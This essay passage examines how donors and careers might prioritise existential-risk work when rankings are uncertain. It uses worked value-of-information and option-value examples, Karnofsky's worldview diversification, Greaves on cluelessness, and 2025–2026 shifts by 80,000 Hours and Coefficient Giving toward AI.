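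The new pathways also allow a rough comparison between maintaining climate policy and expanding it. In Hausfather's results, warming by 2100 is 3.3°C if governments roll back their policies, 2.9°C if they keep them as they were in 2025, and 1.8°C if they strengthen them rapidly. Maintaining policies therefore avoids about 0.4°C of warming, and expanding them avoids about another 1.1°C. The figures are approximate because the pathways come from different models and the rollback pathway assumes a more divided world. Still, they suggest that defending past gains in climate policy does not yet matter more than adding to them.

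Monitoring is easy to cut because it doesn't lower any risk by itself. Yet the satellite studies of climate sensitivity depend on a record maintained since 2001. A gap of several years could hide a slow trend, and later measurements could not fill that gap. Repeated exercises at a health agency are valuable for the same reason, since a single test shows how good the agency is now but not whether it is getting worse.

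## Acting on a ranking that may change

A donor whose ranking may be wrong, or may soon be out of date, can back the factor that looks best now, spread her money over several, choose something that does fairly well in most futures, hold the money until she knows more, or pay for research that could improve the ranking.

An invented example shows how these compare. Spending the whole budget on Factor A, arms control, would lower total existential risk by 1.0 percentage point if the great powers are willing to negotiate (a 60% chance) and by only 0.1 if they aren't. Spending it all on Factor B, emergency food stores, would lower the risk by 0.5 points either way. For both factors, the effect is proportional to spending, so half the budget buys half the reduction.

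| Response | Points saved if powers are willing (60%) | Points saved if they aren't (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on arms control | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| All on food stores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half on each | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| A tenth on finding out, the rest on the better factor | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Wait until the answer is plain, losing 15% of the effect to delay | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

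If the donor has to commit all her money today, arms control is the best choice, saving 0.64 points on average. If she knew whether the powers were willing, she would choose arms control when they were and food stores when they weren't, which would save 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 points on average. The value of information is the difference, 0.16 points. If she spends a share s of her budget on finding out, the rest saves (1 − s) × 0.80 points, which is more than 0.64 as long as s is below 20%.

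The 20% is an upper limit, because research rarely settles such a question. Acting on the result of a study that is right 80% of the time would save about 0.71 points before subtracting the study's cost, so the study would be worth at most 10% of her budget. A study that is right less than 65% of the time would be worth nothing, because arms control would still be ahead after a discouraging result. Research can also be worth more to a group than to any one donor. A fifth of a $1 million budget pays for a small study, but donors who together have $200 million could spend up to $40 million on the same question.

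Splitting the money here does worse than spending it all on arms control, because each dollar moved to food stores saves less on average. Splitting can do better when returns diminish. If each programme's effect grew with the square root of its spending, half on each would save 0.81 points, compared with 0.64 for arms control alone. So splitting suits governments and the largest foundations, which have enough money to use up the cheap opportunities in any one field.

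Food stores have the lowest average but do best in the worst case, which matters most to someone who doesn't trust the 60% estimate. Arms control stays ahead as long as the chance of willing powers is above 44%, so a small error in the estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the donor could say only that the chance was between 20% and 80%, food stores would be easier to defend. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have argued that in cases like this it can be reasonable to look for a policy that does acceptably well in as many futures as possible, instead of the one with the best average. If the 60% estimate is right after all, choosing food stores lowers the average by 0.14 points.

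### Specialists within a portfolio

Ord thinks the world needs a portfolio of work on many risks, while an individual will often do better to specialise. These views are compatible because specialists in different fields together form a portfolio.

Suppose it takes five years to learn a field, and four people with forty-year careers want to cover four fields. If each learns one, they have 140 productive years between them, but if each learns all four, they have only 80. Each specialist runs a greater risk of choosing work that turns out to matter little. But an altruist who cares about total existential risk has no special reason to hedge her own career rather than everyone's combined effort.

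Ord also advises people to give weight to personal fit and leverage when they choose. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* raises two doubts about this. The risks may differ so much in importance that years of retraining would be worthwhile, or fit may hardly matter because every risk needs many kinds of work. The second doubt seems right for some skills. A treaty lawyer could work on nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI without retraining, but a virologist has fewer choices.

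Specialists can crowd into one field just as donors can. If everyone follows the same ranking, the world ends up without a portfolio.

### Keeping a choice open

In a 1974 paper about wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open can be valuable even to someone who cares only about average results. A government that preserves a forest can still build there later, but one that builds can't get the forest back. If the government expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, that is a reason to preserve it for now.

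The same reasoning applies to a team of arms inspectors. Suppose a foundation could close the team and spend the money on another project that would lower risk by 0.30 points. If treaty talks open within three years, which has a 30% chance of happening, the team would lower risk by 0.80 points. Otherwise it would achieve nothing. Keeping the team permanently would therefore lower risk by an expected 0.24 points, so closing it looks better.

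But the foundation could also keep the team for three years, then close it if no talks had begun. By then the other project would save only 0.20 points. This plan is worth 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.38 points, which is more than closing the team now. The option to close it later adds 0.14 points to the value of keeping it.

The argument depends on the foundation learning something during the three years, and on the team being hard to replace. If the foundation could hire equally good inspectors in a month, it should close the team and rehire when talks began. Waiting can also remove options, because money that a donor holds back until after a treaty deadline can no longer help with that treaty.

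Resources that suit many purposes also keep choices open. Ord recommends "knowledge and capacity building, over direct work" when the danger is far off, for the reason he calls nearsightedness. Money seems the most flexible resource, but somebody has to find good uses for it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but most of this money is held up because very few people can vet proposals. The post was recruiting for one of the funders, so it may overstate the shortage. But Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, also says in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A useful reserve therefore includes people who can judge projects in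 several fields.

### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, developed a policy for dividing money among causes when the disagreement goes deeper than a few uncertain numbers. In *Worldview Diversification*, its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) calls a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving a "worldview". One worldview favours charities that help the global poor, another favours helping farm animals, and another favours reducing the risk of global catastrophes. They differ on facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty. Karnofsky defined worldview diversification as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the foundation found highly plausible.

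He began with the case against it, which is that the best worldview might be thousands of times better than the others. By his figures, campaigns for caged hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if chickens don't suffer in a way that matters. A funder that cares only about average results might then do best to follow its best guess, even if it's probably wrong.

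His main reply was that returns diminish. He thought that, at the relevant scale, ten times as much money for causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a standard budget does five units of good when spent on the best and one unit when spent on any of the others. Spending ten budgets on the best achieves ten units, while spending one on each achieves fourteen. With ten worldviews and these diminishing returns, concentrating does more good only if the best is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

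Karnofsky also imagined people with different values negotiating before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would support everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, but everyone else would gain far more.

Working in several areas also builds expertise that a funder can use if its views change, and it makes mistakes easier to spot. If a funder backs a single long shot with a 10% chance of success, it learns very little when the project fails. If it backs ten such projects and their results are independent, it has a 65% chance of at least one success, so ten failures would be a reason to question its judgement.

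Karnofsky thought the policy made no sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for someone confident that one cause is far better than the rest. The policy also doesn't determine how much each worldview should get, so it can't replace a ranking of security factors. It is most useful when the people ranking them disagree about something that more research is unlikely to settle.

### Cluelessness

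In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a harder problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when we have good reasons to expect good effects from an action and good reasons to expect bad ones, and no idea how to weigh them. Greaves thinks we can ignore unpredictable effects on the far future when we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. Almost anything we do has effects like these. For example, helping someone across a road might change which children people have, and one of those children's descendants might start or prevent a war.

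The dispute over economic growth is an example. Greaves and Tarsney find it unclear whether faster growth would raise or lower existential risk, partly because it could bring human-level AI sooner. If the values of powerful governments and companies tend to improve over time, earlier AI would leave those values less time to improve before it arrives.

Suppose growth would either lower or raise the risk by one percentage point, and we can say only that the chance it lowers the risk is between 40% and 60%. The average effect is then between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.2 points. Mogensen argued in 2021 that if this kind of uncertainty affects most of what we do, it undermines many of effective altruism's usual rankings.

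One of several replies is "bracketing", which Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and colleagues proposed in 2025. It means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and choosing based on the rest. This lets us act, but the answer can depend on how we group the effects, and it may mean ignoring the long-term effects that longtermists care about most.

Greaves and Tarsney offer a partial defence of work on existential risk. Most attempts to influence the far future depend on long, speculative chains of cause and effect, but extinction can't be undone, so there is a clear reason to expect the benefit of preventing it to last. This defence covers only the value of preventing a catastrophe. We may still be clueless about whether growth, or a stronger world government, would make one less likely. The defence therefore supports targeted work more than broad work. Screening orders for dangerous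 genetic material, for example, lowers the risk through a short chain of events that people can check.

Spreading effort across factors doesn't generally solve the problem. If two factors each have an average effect somewhere between −0.2 and +0.2, splitting the money evenly between them still gives an average effect in that range. Funding more projects makes an extreme result less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the programme as a whole helps.

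Splitting money between two factors can help when both depend on the same unknown in opposite ways. Suppose that in one possible world a growth programme lowers risk by 1.0 point and strict safety rules raise it by 0.2, because they slow useful research. In another world, growth raises risk by 1.0 point and the rules lower it by 1.6. Either policy alone could raise risk, but spending half the money on each would lower it by 0.4 points in the first world and 0.3 in the second. Finding such a pair, however, requires knowing a good deal about how each factor works.

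### Preparing for anything

Some people would rather rely less on probabilities. The four readers who criticised Ord's chapter took this view from Nassim Taleb's work on "black swans", rare events that hardly anyone foresees and that have enormous effects. They argue that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on calculations of risk and return when they should have made sure they could survive a disaster they hadn't predicted.

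The readers apply two lessons from finance to human survival. The first is to build resilience, which includes supplies for survival and the energy, building materials and preserved knowledge needed for recovery. The second is to spread people over a larger area, for instance by setting up refuges on islands. They don't recommend colonies on other planets, because those would take too long and already attract a lot of money. They admit that their approach is brutal, since it accepts that part of the population may die.

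They would also adjust spending as warning signs appear. They don't say how much resilience is enough before work on particular risks begins, and that seems hard to decide without comparing what the next dollar would achieve if spent on resilience or on something else.

That comparison depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is. Suppose a sum of money could either halve the existential risk from catastrophes that supplies and refuges would help people survive, or remove a tenth of all other existential risk. Spending it on resilience is better only if the first kind of risk makes up more than a sixth of the total. On Ord's estimates, unaligned AI accounts for about 60% of existential risk, and supplies would do little to reduce it.

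The comparison with banks is also limited, because banks fail often enough for regulators to learn how much capital they should hold, but nobody can learn from past existential catastrophes how much resilience is enough. The resilience position is most persuasive for work that would help against many different disasters at low cost, because that work wouldn't be a poor choice even if the probabilities were badly wrong.

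### What it costs to switch

Moving to a new option means losing some output, even if the option is better. If the new option produces 10% more per year and moving loses half a year's output, moving is worthwhile only if the advantage lasts more than five years. If the advantage starts at 10% and shrinks by a fifth every year, the total gain never exceeds half a year's output, so moving is never worthwhile.

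Some resources are harder to move to a new priority than others. Donors can redirect next year's grants fairly easily, but a scientist might lose three years of output while retraining. The scientist would then need thirty years to make up the loss if work on the new priority were 10% more valuable, or six years if it were 50% more valuable. This is a reason for new recruits to respond to a changed ranking before established specialists do. If a tenth of the people in a field leave each year and their replacements all go to the new priority, about half the workforce will be working on it after seven years without anyone retraining.

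Moving people can also destroy expertise that the old field will need later. If the field might become urgent again, it may be worth paying a small team to stay.

When a field rises in a ranking, it is hard to tell whether it has become more valuable or just more fashionable. Suppose two fields are equally valuable, but each year a specialist gets new, inaccurate estimates of both and moves whenever the other one looks better. She will move every other year on average. If each move loses her half a year's output, she loses a quarter of her work and gains nothing. Forecasters disagree about the largest risks, so errors of this kind are likely, and a factor that has just jumped to the top of a ranking may be there partly because someone overestimated it.

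People can protect themselves against this by deciding in advance what would make them reconsider. In the arms control example, food stores overtake arms control when the chance that the powers are willing falls below 44%. But suppose an arms control specialist has five working years left and would lose half a year's output by moving. She should wait until food stores are at least 10% better, which happens when the chance falls to about 39%. She could write down that figure, the evidence she would use to estimate the chance, and the date of her next review.

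### 80,000 Hours turns towards advanced AI

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the top of its ranking stayed the same, but it changed how much of its own work went to AI.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives several reasons for the change. AGI seemed likely to arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and relatively few people were working on the risks. Laws and norms weren't yet fixed, so people could still influence them. The organisation also lacked the staff to cover AI safety well while researching other subjects.

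It kept its old articles and podcasts online and continued to list other jobs, but with a higher bar for including them. It planned to do little or no research on careers in areas unrelated to AI, and to do less to build the effective altruism community. It would still cover biosecurity where AI affected the danger. It acknowledged that this would leave areas unrelated to AI more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

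Critics objected to both the decision and how 80,000 Hours had made it. The forum post *80000 Hours pivots to AI* complained that there had been no public consultation and said that about 80% of new content would be about AGI. Another critic said the organisation was "effectively saying the analysis is done", when comparing causes had always been central to its work. Arden Koehler, replying for the organisation, said that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but a narrower goal makes the organisation less likely to notice when a different one would be better.

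80,000 Hours admitted that it was "taking a bet" and said it would have a fairly high threshold for changing course. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A forum user called untanglerfish asked it to commit publicly to returning to its broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or AI models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. This seems a good suggestion, because a missed target is harder to explain away once it is public.

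The forecast has since moved slightly later. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI "by 2030", and it now says "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. Keeping its strategy, as it has done, is reasonable if a few more years don't end the opportunity to influence AI, but the extra time makes slower projects, such as training new specialists, more worthwhile than they seemed in 2025.

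### Coefficient Giving spends more on AI

Coefficient Giving has also moved towards AI, but its budget was growing, so it didn't have to give up as much. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion. Grants for technical AI safety research more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million.

The chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave two main reasons. The first was an evidential change. He had expected AI progress to slow down, but year after year the people who expected AGI soon had predicted better than he had. He noted that extrapolating recent trends, as they did, can also cause financial bubbles. The second was a causal change in tractability. More capable AI systems made useful safety experiments easier to run, so progress on safety now depended mainly on money and skilled people rather than on finding promising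 lines of research.

Berger says the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It spreads its money over work that seems "robustly good across many different futures", and it has a team preparing for the possibility that AGI arrives soon. He also warned that its AI giving might not grow much in 2026, because it would rather help start groups that could use far more money later. For example, in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time.

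The clearest loss was the Forecasting Fund, which paid for better predictions about dangers such as AI and biotechnology. Coefficient Giving closed the fund on 30 March 2026 and did not give a reason in its notice, although it still makes some important forecasting grants through other funds. The closure could be a mistake if it reduces research on which risks deserve funding, but it could also lead to better research if the remaining grants have to compete with direct work on AI.

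In July the funder also increased its global health funding, raising its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for cost-effective ways to help the world's poor. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge and attributes it mainly to growing expectations of future giving.

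The post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) praises the grant but argues that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell now depend on the same volatile assets, which it takes to be AI wealth. If so, spreading grants over many causes gives less protection than it seems to, because a fall in AI company shares could cut the budgets for AI safety and malaria nets at the same time. The post also notes that both organisations had lowered their minimum standards for cost-effectiveness that year, as one would expect with diminishing returns.

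Coefficient Giving said in September that it was speeding up its spending across its whole portfolio (*We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving*, 2026). It has also announced that it is urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity because transformative AI may arrive soon and the world isn't ready.

A foundation whose budget grows more slowly has to make harder choices. In October 2026 the Ford Foundation (2026), which has an endowment of $18 billion, announced a new strategy centred on democracy and the rule of law, with global cooperation among its seven funding areas. Its president said that "conditions have changed" since the last review. The strategy bears on security factors such as strong institutions, though Ford doesn't present it as work on existential risk. UA.News' *Ford Foundation plans $700 million in grants for 2027* reports that the foundation will phase out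 some current programmes and that some grantees may lose their funding. Ford hasn't yet said which ones, so for now much of the disruption falls on grantees that can't tell whether to keep their staff.
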